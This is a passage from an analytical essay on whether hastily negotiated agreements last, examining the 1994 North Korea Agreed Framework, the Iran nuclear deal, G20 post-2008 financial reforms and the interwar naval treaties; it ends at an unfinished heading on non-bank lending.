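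The parties might still have signed a slightly better text. The preamble says that they want to end all nuclear tests and will continue negotiations, but no article sets a date for the next round. Adding a date would not have required inspectors or any change in Soviet policy, though it might not have achieved much. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did meet every five years. Important non-nuclear countries used the 1975 and 1980 meetings to criticise the superpowers for failing to agree on a full ban, but the tests continued.

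## Why the 1994 deal with North Korea collapsed, and whether a slower one would have lasted

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994, broke down after eight years, and critics have often blamed its text. It is debatable whether it was negotiated in haste. American officials counted sixteen months of negotiations in a fact sheet issued that day, *U.S.-Democratic People's Republic of Korea Agreed Framework* (1994). But the talks were deadlocked for much of that time, and the two governments settled the main terms in the four months after a war scare.

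### From the fuel rods to Geneva

In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections. IAEA inspectors suspected it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted, and it would not let them into two waste sites where they might have found out. American and North Korean officials met that June, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal. According to *1994 Agreed Framework*, a history on the GlobalSecurity website, a second round in July set guidelines for a solution, but the talks then stalled.

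In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, which destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had run. The United States estimated that the rods contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The Clinton administration considered bombing the plant where North Korea could extract the plutonium. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, later said that strikes would almost certainly have led to war, according to the History News Network's *The Part of Jimmy Carter's Legacy Everyone Wants to Forget*.

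Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the nuclear programme while the two governments talked. The Diplomat's *How Jimmy Carter Stopped the Second Korean War* (2025) credits the visit with preventing a war. Kim died three weeks later, but his son Kim Jong Il continued the negotiations.

### What each side promised

North Korea agreed to shut down the small reactor and its reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and to stop building two much larger reactors. IAEA inspectors would monitor all these sites. In return, a US-led international consortium would build two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors are harder to use for making bombs, partly because operators have to shut them down to remove fuel. Until the first reactor was ready, the consortium would deliver 500,000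 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

The agreement tied North Korea's later obligations to the construction of two light-water reactors. North Korea would have to account fully for its past plutonium before it received the key nuclear parts for the first one. It would then send its old fuel rods abroad as the parts arrived, start dismantling its own reactors when the first new one was finished, and finish dismantling them when the second was complete. Neither government had to give up everything at the start, but any delay in construction would postpone North Korea's most important obligations.

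### Would more time have produced a better text?

Critics of the Agreed Framework most often complain about how it handled uranium. A country can make the explosive core of a bomb from plutonium or from highly enriched uranium, which it can produce in centrifuges. The agreement listed the plutonium facilities, but its only provision on enrichment was North Korea's promise to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which North and South Korea had renounced enrichment plants. The two Koreas had never agreed on how to inspect each other.

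The Americans knew that the deal did not explicitly ban uranium enrichment. Gallucci told a Senate committee in December 1994 that the United States would treat any move to enrich uranium as a breach. Negotiators should have included an explicit ban, which would have taken one sentence and made later accusations harder to dispute. Verifying a ban would have been much harder. Centrifuges fit into ordinary buildings, so inspectors would have needed access to much of the country, and North Korea had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty over just two waste sites. Inspectors would also have found little in 1994, because North Korea got most of its foreign centrifuge technology later in the decade. Another six months of talks would probably have improved little beyond the wording.

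The deal's legal form was also weak. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes it as an executive agreement, which the president made alone but could carry out only with Congress's help. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil, but those powers did not include control of the budget. *Critical Analysis of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2002), which is based on a military master's thesis, concludes that the United States could change or abandon the deal without legal consequences.

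Slower negotiations would probably have made it harder to win support in Congress. Eighteen days after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses, and many of them disliked the deal. Clinton's officials had expected to spend about $5 million on the first oil shipment and to leave most of the later cost to other countries. The United States eventually paid about $400 million to the consortium, Congress fought over the money, and oil often arrived late. A treaty would have needed the votes of 67 senators, which Clinton had little hope of getting. A treaty might not have lasted longer, either. In June 2002 President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved 88 to 2 thirty years earlier.

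The negotiators deferred the accounting for North Korea's past plutonium production because the country would not accept it sooner. American officials said they would have preferred earlier inspections but saw no technical risk in waiting, since the waste would still be there. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Assessing the Agreed Framework* (1997), the American critics Victor Gilinsky and Henry Sokolski wanted North Korea to dismantle its plutonium plants as the new reactors went up. They asked how the United States could make it do so once the reactors were finished and American leverage was gone.

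The reactors never reached the stage at which North Korea had to accept inspections and account for its nuclear material. The consortium poured the first concrete in August 2002, about a year before the whole project was due to be finished, and no key parts ever arrived. North Korea had refused these inspections throughout the talks, and there is no sign that it would have given in if the talks had lasted longer. The Americans could have asked for a fixed inspection date that did not depend on construction, but North Korea would then have lost its main leverage for getting the reactors.

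The promises of better relations were vague as well. The agreement provided for liaison offices, and eventually ambassadors as the two countries resolved their other disputes, but set no dates. The offices never opened. The only firm deadline among these promises required both governments to reduce trade barriers within three months, but the United States made only minor changes in January 1995 and kept most of its sanctions until 2000. Martin, in *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool*, describes American policy in 1999 as still at a crossroads between accommodation and confrontation. Better drafting could not have solved this problem, because Washington had not decided how friendly it wanted to be.

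### The collapse

In October 2002 James Kelly became the first senior Bush administration official to negotiate in Pyongyang. According to the Center for American Progress, his visit set off the events that ended the agreement. He accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. American officials said North Korea had admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods, and it tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

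The United States had good reason for suspicion, but the danger from uranium was not immediate. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* reports that the CIA had seen large purchases of centrifuge materials in 2001 but thought the plant was at least three years from operating. Once running, it might have made enough uranium for two or more weapons a year. By contrast, the plutonium in the fuel rods was available within months. *Did North Korea Cheat?* warns against worst-case readings of limited intelligence and argues that Washington should have dealt with the plutonium first and left enrichment to the final stages of disarmament.

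Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, calls the US decision to walk away "disastrous" in his chapter summary in Stanford University Press's *Table of Contents for Hinge Points*. North Korean officials showed him about 2,000 centrifuges in 2010, so the Bush administration was right that North Korea wanted enrichment, even if it overstated how much North Korea had in 2002. But ending the freeze did not stop the centrifuges, and it gave North Korea access to plutonium that the freeze had kept out of its reach.

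### The plutonium that North Korea did not make

By a rough estimate, the freeze kept North Korea from obtaining enough plutonium for about a dozen bombs. The small reactor could have produced about 6 kilograms a year, or nearly 50 over the eight years, in addition to the 25 to 30 kilograms already in the rods. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms.

The two unfinished reactors could have made far more plutonium. American officials expected "hundreds of kilograms" a year from them. Atomic Archive's *Going Critical* (2004), a review of a history by Gallucci and two other former officials, Joel Wit and Daniel Poneman, puts North Korea's potential output at about thirty Nagasaki-sized weapons a year. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) estimated 10 to 12 weapons a year. The higher figure is closer to the American officials' estimate, since thirty such bombs would need about 180 kilograms. Both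 weapon estimates assume that North Korea would have finished the reactors, which is far from certain, because its economy was collapsing and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people in the 1990s.

North Korea never completed the two reactors, even after the freeze ended. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, put its whole stock of plutonium at the end of 2020 at 25 to 48 kilograms, a fraction of what American officials had expected the reactors to make in one year. They also estimate that North Korea had 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, though they call this figure highly uncertain. At 25 kilograms a bomb, the amount the IAEA uses for planning, that would be enough for 26 to 36 bombs. Their estimates of the number of weapons North Korea could have are:

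| End of year | Estimated weapons |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0 |
| 2008 | 4–6 |
| 2016 | about 25 |
| 2020 | about 45 |

Defenders of the deal point out that the growth came after it collapsed. Wit, Poneman and Gallucci helped negotiate it, so they have a personal interest in its reputation, but these figures support them on plutonium. Critics can reply that North Korea built most of its later arsenal with uranium, which the inspectors were not monitoring. The Heritage Foundation suspected from the start, in *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang*, that North Korea signed "simply to buy time".

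Hecker assumes instead that North Korea pursued bombs and diplomacy at the same time and might have given up the bombs for the right incentives, according to *Hinge Points*, the Arms Control Association's review of his book. Nobody can test this, because the United States never delivered the full incentives. But even if North Korea was only stalling, it produced no new plutonium for eight years, so the deal was good for its neighbours.

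### The Iran deal took longer and lasted less

The nuclear deal with Iran is a useful comparison because its negotiators had more time and avoided several weaknesses of the 1994 deal. Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) concluded it in July 2015 after about two years of talks, which had produced an interim agreement in November 2013. Wendy Sherman, who led the American team for most of that time, had earlier coordinated policy on North Korea. The text and its annexes run to about 159 pages, compared with about four for the Agreed Framework.

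The Iran deal limited enrichment directly. Iran could run 5,060 centrifuges at its main plant, keep 300 kilograms of uranium and enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent, whereas bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Inspectors could follow the uranium from the mine to the centrifuge and ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran objected, a commission of the parties could order it to open the site within 24 days of the request, and Iran, Russia and China together lacked the votes to block the order. Any of the six powers could also bring back UN sanctions through a "snapback" procedure that no country could veto.

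The main limits had expiry dates:

| Provision | Due to end |
|---|---|
| UN Security Council resolution, including snapback | October 2025 |
| Cap on working centrifuges | 2026 |
| Limits on the amount and enrichment of uranium | 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore | 2041 |

Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. Opponents argued that the deal let Iran wait for the limits to expire and then build a large enrichment industry legally. Supporters replied that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits, and that ten or fifteen years of limits were better than none.

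President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected to the deal's expiry dates, its inspections and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles. Iran waited a year before breaking the limits. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions that August, seven weeks before it was due to expire, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran, Russia and China did not accept that the move was legal.

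The United States kept to the Agreed Framework for eight years, but to the longer and more careful Iran nuclear deal for less than three. Two cases cannot establish that slow agreements are fragile, and the Iran deal was better in other ways. Inspectors could show what Iran was doing, which left much less to argue about than there had been with North Korea in 2002. But both deals were political commitments that a new president inherited from a rival party, and neither had secure support in Congress. In September 2015, 58 senators opposed the Iran deal, and the 42 who supported it filibustered to prevent a vote on rejecting it. Obama could not have got it through the Senate as a treaty. Both agreements ended because they lacked lasting political support, which the extra time and detail did not give the Iran deal.

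### Evidence from larger sets of agreements

Research on ceasefires gives more support to careful drafting. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, studied how long peace lasted after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will end at a given moment if it has lasted until then. She accounted for other influences on that risk, such as how destructive the war had been and whether one side had clearly won. *Scraps of Paper?* reports that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. The helpful terms included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions to settle disputes.

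Enemies who already want peace may find it easier to agree on strong terms, which would make those terms look more effective than they are. In her later book *Peace Time*, Fortna finds instead that states usually put more effort into an agreement where peace is hardest to keep. If so, her results may understate the benefit of strong terms. Chiba (2015), in *Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?*, describes earlier evidence as mixed and tries to correct for this kind of bias by estimating an agreement's strength and the length of the peace together.

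Other researchers put more weight on why the parties agreed. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, find that ceasefires made under outside pressure are significantly more likely to fail. They argue that even strong terms will often not be enough if one side thinks it could get a better deal by fighting again. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace?*, examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and concluded that mediators help enemies to agree but can also create artificial incentives, which weaken as the mediator loses influence and leave the agreement less durable. Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* includes Carter's 1994 visit among its cases.

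These studies are only indirect evidence about haste, because they measure terms or pressure rather than drafting time. They also deal mostly with wars and military crises. The Agreed Framework had no joint commission where the United States could have raised its accusation about enrichment. Fortna's evidence suggests that this was a real weakness, and the negotiators could have fixed it fairly quickly. The Iran deal had such a commission, but it was of little use once the American president wanted to leave. The theory about mediators fits the Korean case only loosely, because Carter's influence ended within weeks and the freeze lasted eight years.

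For both deals, who will defend the agreement at home matters more. In *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, Nzelibe (2018) argues that treaties are most fragile when governments adopt them with little domestic opposition. He compares cases and does not test the claim statistically. Legislatures often approved investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, with almost no opposition, and several countries abandoned or renegotiated them after losing expensive lawsuits. African governments likewise turned against the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Trade agreements faced fierce opposition and often passed by narrow margins, but governments stayed in them even after losing cases.

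Nzelibe attributes the difference to the groups that support and oppose each kind of agreement. A fight over a trade agreement discourages half-hearted supporters and leaves organised exporters with money at stake. If a government later threatens to leave, these exporters defend the agreement and can warn that other countries will retaliate. Investment treaties spread their benefits among many investors who have never had to organise. The costs of these treaties are also hard to predict, so opponents appear only after the first big lawsuit.

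The trade example looks weaker than it did in 2018, because the United States has since blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. Nzelibe also writes about treaties that courts can enforce, and neither nuclear deal was one. Both deals faced much opposition from the beginning, so a domestic fight is not enough to make an agreement last.

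But his point about organised supporters helps explain what happened. South Korean companies were building most of the North Korean reactors, so few American businesses would lose money if the project stopped. The Iran deal had at least one large American beneficiary, Boeing, which had agreed in 2016 to sell Iran 80 aircraft with a list price of $16.6 billion. When Trump withdrew, Boeing said it would follow the government's lead, and it never delivered the planes.

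## Were the G20's financial promises of 2008 and 2009 kept?

The G20's promises after the 2008 financial crisis were political commitments, like the nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran, but they have held up better. The large economies turned most of them into law, usually years late. Some important rules are still unfinished eighteen years after Lehman Brothers failed.

### Three summits in ten months

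The leaders first met in Washington on 15 November 2008, two months after Lehman's failure. They agreed on common principles and gave their finance ministers a list of tasks, many of them due by the end of March. In London on 2 April 2009 they turned the Financial Stability Forum, a small club of regulators, into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which has more members and monitors the reforms. Most of the specific promises came from Pittsburgh that September:

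- Regulators would write rules by the end of 2010 making banks hold more and better capital, and would aim to apply them by the end of 2012.
- Standardised derivatives would go through clearing houses by the end of 2012, and firms would report privately traded derivatives to central databases.
- Governments would develop ways to deal with a large failing bank without a public rescue.
- Banks would stop paying staff in ways that encouraged excessive risks. According to Hamilton (2009), in *G-20 Calls for Broad Financial Regulatory Reform*, supervisors would be able to demand more capital from firms with bad pay policies.

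In their Pittsburgh statement, the leaders of the G20 (2009) said they had set themselves "strict and precise timetables".

The G20's leaders could promise so much so quickly because they only had to agree on aims, not write the rules or get them ratified. They deferred questions such as how much capital was enough and which derivatives counted as standardised, leaving experts to argue over them. O'Brien and Gowan think that many of the G20's successes came from adjusting existing international institutions. The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors negotiate capital standards, dates from 1974. The Financial Stability Forum issued recommendations in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, and its successor, the FSB, was still tracking two of them in 2022.

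### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, mostly money from shareholders. If a bank has lent $100 and loses $5, it becomes insolvent with $4 of capital but survives with $10. Regulators set minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count more than safe ones.

The Basel Committee published the first part of its new standards, Basel III, in December 2010, on the schedule G20 leaders had set at Pittsburgh. It raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Banks had until 2019 to comply in full, so the regulators had already given up the leaders' aim of applying the rules by 2012.

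The second part took until December 2017. It dealt with Romano's criticism that the previous accord let banks use their own risk ratings. Under the new "output floor", a bank that calculates its own risk-weighted assets must use a figure of at least 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At 7 per cent, it then needs about $5.1 billion of capital instead of $3.5 billion.

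Countries were supposed to apply the 2017 Basel III standards by January 2023, a year later than first planned because of the pandemic. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), which a group led by Randal Quarles wrote at the G20's request, found that the United States and Britain had not done so. Britain plans to start in 2027. The European Union has applied most of the package but postponed the rules on trading losses. Argentina and Australia had not started on those rules, and Mexico had not published a draft of the output floor. The review estimates that Basel III will have taken nearly 20 years from conception to full use.

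American regulators first proposed rules to carry out the 2017 standards in July 2023. Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal went well beyond the international text and failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it. In March 2026 the regulators proposed new rules that would reduce capital requirements. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the reduction in required core capital at up to 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and 7.8 per cent for community banks. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) gives 2.4 per cent for the largest banks, probably because the two estimates cover different parts of the package.

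The Federal Reserve has also softened its stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and are used to set its capital requirement. On 30 September 2026 it voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) argues that this makes the tests more transparent and the requirements less volatile. The changes may also help banks prepare for the test rather than for a real recession.

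The delay is easier to criticise than the dilution, because these changes are small compared with the capital that banks added after the crisis. In the Basel Committee's surveys, the core capital of large international banks rose from about 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to more than 13 per cent in 2024. A 4.8 per cent cut would take a bank from 13 per cent to roughly 12.4 per cent. It is also debatable whether the American proposals break the Pittsburgh promise at all, since existing American rules are stricter than the international minimum in several respects.

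### Derivatives and the missed deadline

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Before the crisis, firms made most of these contracts privately, and regulators could not see who owed what to whom. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, and the US government rescued it the day after Lehman failed.

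A clearing house reduces this danger by standing between the two sides of each contract. Suppose firm A owes B $10 million, B owes C $10 million, and C owes A $10 million. If A fails, B doesn't get its money and may be unable to pay C. If all three contracts go through a clearing house, they cancel out and nobody owes anything. The clearing house also collects collateral from its members so it can cover most losses if one of them fails.

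The Pittsburgh wording on OTC derivatives, quoted in the FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2012), was less strict than it appeared. Standardised contracts had to trade on exchanges or electronic platforms only "where appropriate", and the leaders did not define "standardised". The end-2012 deadline appeared in the sentence on trading and clearing but not in the one on reporting.

Most governments missed the G20's end-2012 deadline for derivatives reform. By October 2012 only the United States had passed a law requiring platform trading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing G-20 Reform of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets*. On 28 November, five weeks before the deadline, regulators from Europe, Asia and the Americas met to discuss how their rules would apply across borders. They then issued a statement titled *Joint Press Statement of Leaders on Operating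 Principles and Areas of Exploration* (CFTC, 2012), which suggests they still had much to settle. The EU's first clearing requirements took effect in June 2016 and its platform-trading rule in January 2018.

Outside observers found it hard to score this record. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that marks countries from −1 to +1, gave Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy and South Korea full marks for their work on derivatives after the 2011 summit. Its *2012 Los Cabos G20 Final Compliance Report* (2013) gave the same six 0, meaning "work in progress". The lower scores probably do not mean that these countries had gone backwards, since a country can earn full marks for preparing a law while the deadline is years away, but not once it has passed.

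The G20's promise to reform derivatives markets now looks largely kept. Clearing houses handle roughly three quarters of interest rate derivatives by face value, compared with perhaps a quarter in 2009. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) calls the reforms "largely complete", because the countries that lack the rules account for a small share of trading. But progress among those countries has almost stopped, and in five years no further FSB member adopted comprehensive reporting rules. Clearing houses also handle a much smaller share of currency derivatives, most of which the US Treasury exempted from mandatory clearing in November 2012. Legal barriers still prevent regulators in different countries from sharing much of the data that firms report, which makes it less useful for spotting dangers like AIG.

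The reform has also made clearing houses too important to fail. PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report* describes continued progress in crisis planning at the 14 clearing houses that matter to more than one country. But Quarles's group found no information to reassure them that governments had put in place the powers and arrangements needed for a clearing house's failure.

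### Failing banks and bankers' pay

In 2011 the FSB set out twelve features that a country's system for handling failing financial firms should have. The main idea is "bail-in", in which the authorities cancel some of a bank's bonds or turn them into shares, so that investors rather than taxpayers bear the losses. A further standard in 2015 required the world's 30 or so most important banks to keep enough capital and suitable bonds for this purpose. By 2022 all the banks subject to the final requirement appeared to meet it.

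The FSB's 2021 evaluation found that these reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to close, and that their benefits to society exceeded their costs. Market indicators suggested that investors found the reforms credible. Two years later Credit Suisse became the first of the top group to fail. The Swiss authorities had a bail-in plan, but instead they arranged a takeover by UBS, supported by emergency loans and public guarantees, and wrote off some of Credit Suisse's bonds. The guarantees ended within five months at no loss to taxpayers, so the outcome was better than most of the 2008 rescues. Still, a rich country with a bail-in plan ready chose a rescue, which is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Pittsburgh.

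Bail-in does not help a bank that has enough capital but runs out of cash, as Credit Suisse did. Such a bank needs a lender while the authorities reorganise it. In October 2026 an FSB peer review found that fewer than half of FSB members had emergency funding that was clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. International reviewers had pointed out such gaps in several countries as early as 2018.

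The record on pay is mixed. Banks have done more than insurers and asset managers to follow the FSB's standards. Fifteen years after the Dodd-Frank Act, American regulators had still not finished the incentive-pay rule the act required.

### How the FSB judges compliance

The FSB's members are 24 countries and territories, along with the EU and several international bodies, and its decisions create no legal duties. It relies on reviews by other members, reports from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and what governments report about themselves. The results vary widely:

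| Reform | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a bank's exposure to one client | 23 of 24 have rules | Basel Committee monitoring and reviews |
| Powers to watch for risks across the financial system | 24 of 24 complete (2022) | Self-reported |
| Strong and well-resourced bank supervision | 22 of 24 complete (2022) | Self-reported |
| Adequate emergency funding for failing banks | Fewer than half (2026) | Peer review |
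| Data on short-term loans backed by securities | 1 in full, 14 in part, 9 not at all | FSB monitoring |

The supervision figure shows the problem with self-reporting. Nearly every member said in 2022 that it had finished strengthening its supervisors. A few months later Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed, and Quarles's group took the failures as a sign that the quality of supervision was still a problem. A government can truthfully report that it has given supervisors more powers without knowing whether they will use them.

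Outside review can produce high scores, as it does for the limits on a bank's exposure to one client. These limits are easier to check, because a reviewer can compare a national rule with the international one line by line. But the Basel Committee has also given bad marks, finding the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" in December 2014.

The system for dealing with failing banks gets much less scrutiny. The FSB regularly monitors only five of the system's twelve features for banks. In 2016 it published a method for assessing full compliance, but by 2025 nobody had used it. The authorities responsible for individual banks report on them, and the FSB does not publish the results.

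### Speed, legal form or lost attention

Haste explains little of this record. It probably accounts for the deadline on derivatives, which leaders chose before anyone knew how much legislation they would need. But regulators finished the first part of Basel III fifteen months after Pittsburgh, and countries have adopted most of it, though often late. The second part took another seven years and has a worse record. This pattern is the opposite of what Romano's theory would suggest, although the comparison is rough, because countries have had longer to adopt the older rules and the committee may have left the hardest questions until last.

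The promises' non-binding form did more damage, because each government could wait for the others. The European Commission postponed the rules on trading losses because American banks did not yet face them, and British regulators gave a similar reason. A country that kept its promise on time risked putting its banks at a disadvantage, and nobody could penalise the countries that waited. A treaty might not have solved this, because governments that expected penalties would probably have promised less. The EU's rules were also binding law for European banks, but that law allowed the Commission to postpone them.

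Fading attention seems to be the main reason members left reforms unfinished. Quarles's group found that members had made the most progress on recommendations issued soon after the crisis. It suggested that the recent crisis may have motivated them, but also mentioned the disruption of COVID-19. G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, usually to urge members to finish implementing it, with little apparent effect. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), the group's final report, published in October 2026, attributes the problem mainly to national factors, such as differences in laws, markets and political capacity. The report adds that the FSB did not always allow for these differences and sometimes made its recommendations harder to apply than necessary.

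The record therefore supports Coffee's view over Romano's. Leaders got commitments in 2009 that they would have struggled to get in 2019. Banks' resistance in the United States grew roughly as he predicted, though it has so far undone only a small part of the gains. Preparation also mattered, because regulators could hardly have written Basel III in fifteen months without an existing committee and an earlier accord to revise. Romano could fairly answer that adopting a rule does not make it a good one, as the previous Basel accord showed. The FSB found that its reforms brought net benefits, which is some evidence against her, but it was evaluating its own work.

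Quarles's group now recommends that the FSB respond to new risks with broad principles first and add detailed requirements as it learns more. This approach is close to what the leaders did in 2009, and it would suit a crisis whose causes nobody yet understands. But broad principles are hard to check. In 2025 the group warned that the FSB's newest recommendations, on borrowing by firms other than banks, leave governments so much discretion that compliance will be particularly difficult to monitor.

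## When the regulated activity moves elsewhere

The G20's reforms made banks safer but also made some kinds of lending more expensive for them, and other firms took over part of the business. This is an example of displacement. When a rule makes one way of doing something expensive or illegal, people who still want the result turn to the closest substitute the rule doesn't cover. How much of the activity moves depends on how good the substitute is and how quickly people can switch.

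Three quantities determine how much of an agreement's benefit survives:

- c is the share of the original activity that the rule removes;
- s is the fraction of the removed activity that reappears elsewhere;
- h is the harm that each displaced unit does, compared with the same unit of the original activity.

The rule removes c of the original harm, and displacement adds back c × s × h. Total harm therefore falls by

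c(1 − s × h).

Suppose that a ban removes 90 per cent of an activity (c = 0.9) and that 80 per cent of what it removes reappears elsewhere (s = 0.8). The result then depends on h:

| Harm of each displaced unit (h) | Total harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | falls by 83% |
| 1 | falls by 18% |
| 1.5 | rises by 18% |

With these numbers, the ban does no good once h reaches 1.25. Above that, a stricter ban makes things worse because it pushes more people towards the more harmful substitute.

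The value of h also depends on the goal. For the nuclear tests that moved underground after 1963, h was close to 0 for fallout but close to 1 for weapons design, so the test ban cut fallout sharply but hardly slowed the development of new warheads.

### From battleships to cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large numbers of battleships that they could not comfortably afford. Delegates from the three countries, along with France and Italy, met in Washington on 12 November 1921 and signed a treaty twelve weeks later. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

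The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. Navies could build any number of ships within those limits.

The negotiators knew about this gap. The American delegation had proposed a cap on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and other smaller surface warships, according to *Treaty Cruiser*, a history on the GlobalSecurity website. The proposal failed, according to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), because France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines and Britain would not limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to fight them. Fanning thinks the United States could have resolved the dispute only by guaranteeing France's security, which it refused to do. In December the American secretary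 of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed limiting the size of each ship instead of the number.

Navies soon treated the size limit as a target. Cruisers had normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones had usually carried 6-inch guns. After 1922 the main naval powers built "treaty cruisers" of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and no admiral wanted to send a smaller ship against one. France and Japan also expanded their cruiser and submarine fleets to compensate for having fewer battleships, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*.

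The treaty did not cause all of this building. American officers had admired Britain's new 9,750-ton Hawkins-class cruisers, and the US Navy's senior advisory board received a plan for ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920. The shift to cruisers also offset much less than the full savings. The United States scrapped eleven unfinished capital ships totalling about 466,000 tons, while its later allowance of heavy cruisers was 180,000 tons. Even if all those cruisers had replaced battleships, s would have been only about 0.4 by tonnage. This estimate leaves out submarines and smaller cruisers, but it fits a remark of the time, quoted by Fanning, that the race had slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot".

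The treaty did less to improve relations between Britain and the United States, because the two governments began to quarrel about cruisers. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes. The Americans had few bases in the Pacific and wanted fewer, larger ships with a longer range. The conference failed. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes 1927 as the low point in relations between the two countries.

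### What the London treaty changed

The naval powers tried again in London in 1930 and reached agreement after three months. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, credits their determination not to repeat the failure at Geneva, and the Depression, which had strained every government's budget. The new treaty divided cruisers by the size of their guns and limited both kinds:

| Cruisers allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan |
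|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (guns above 6.1 inches) | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| Light (guns up to 6.1 inches) | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |

The treaty also limited destroyers and submarines. Most new submarines could not exceed 2,000 tons, according to the text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on NavWeaps. France and Italy did not accept the limits on total tonnage in these classes.

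The limits had some effect. The United States had planned 23 heavy cruisers but agreed to complete no more than 15 before 1936, and Britain cancelled three, according to *The Naval Treaty*, a newspaper report of the British navy minister's statement to Parliament. But the American allowance was larger than the existing fleet, so the United States started building to make up the difference, as Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* points out.

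Naval building then shifted again, to light cruisers. The American, British and Japanese navies built light cruisers about as large and powerful as heavy ones, according to a post on a forum run by the IET, a British engineering institution. Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which the navy replaced with ten 8-inch guns from 1939. This time, though, the total tonnage of light cruisers was limited too, so a navy that built bigger ones had to build fewer.

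Closing the gap caused political trouble in Japan, where many naval officers thought their country had accepted too little. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both treaties expired at the end of 1936. Hall concludes that the system was vulnerable because it left out some important countries and weapons.

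### Lending outside banks

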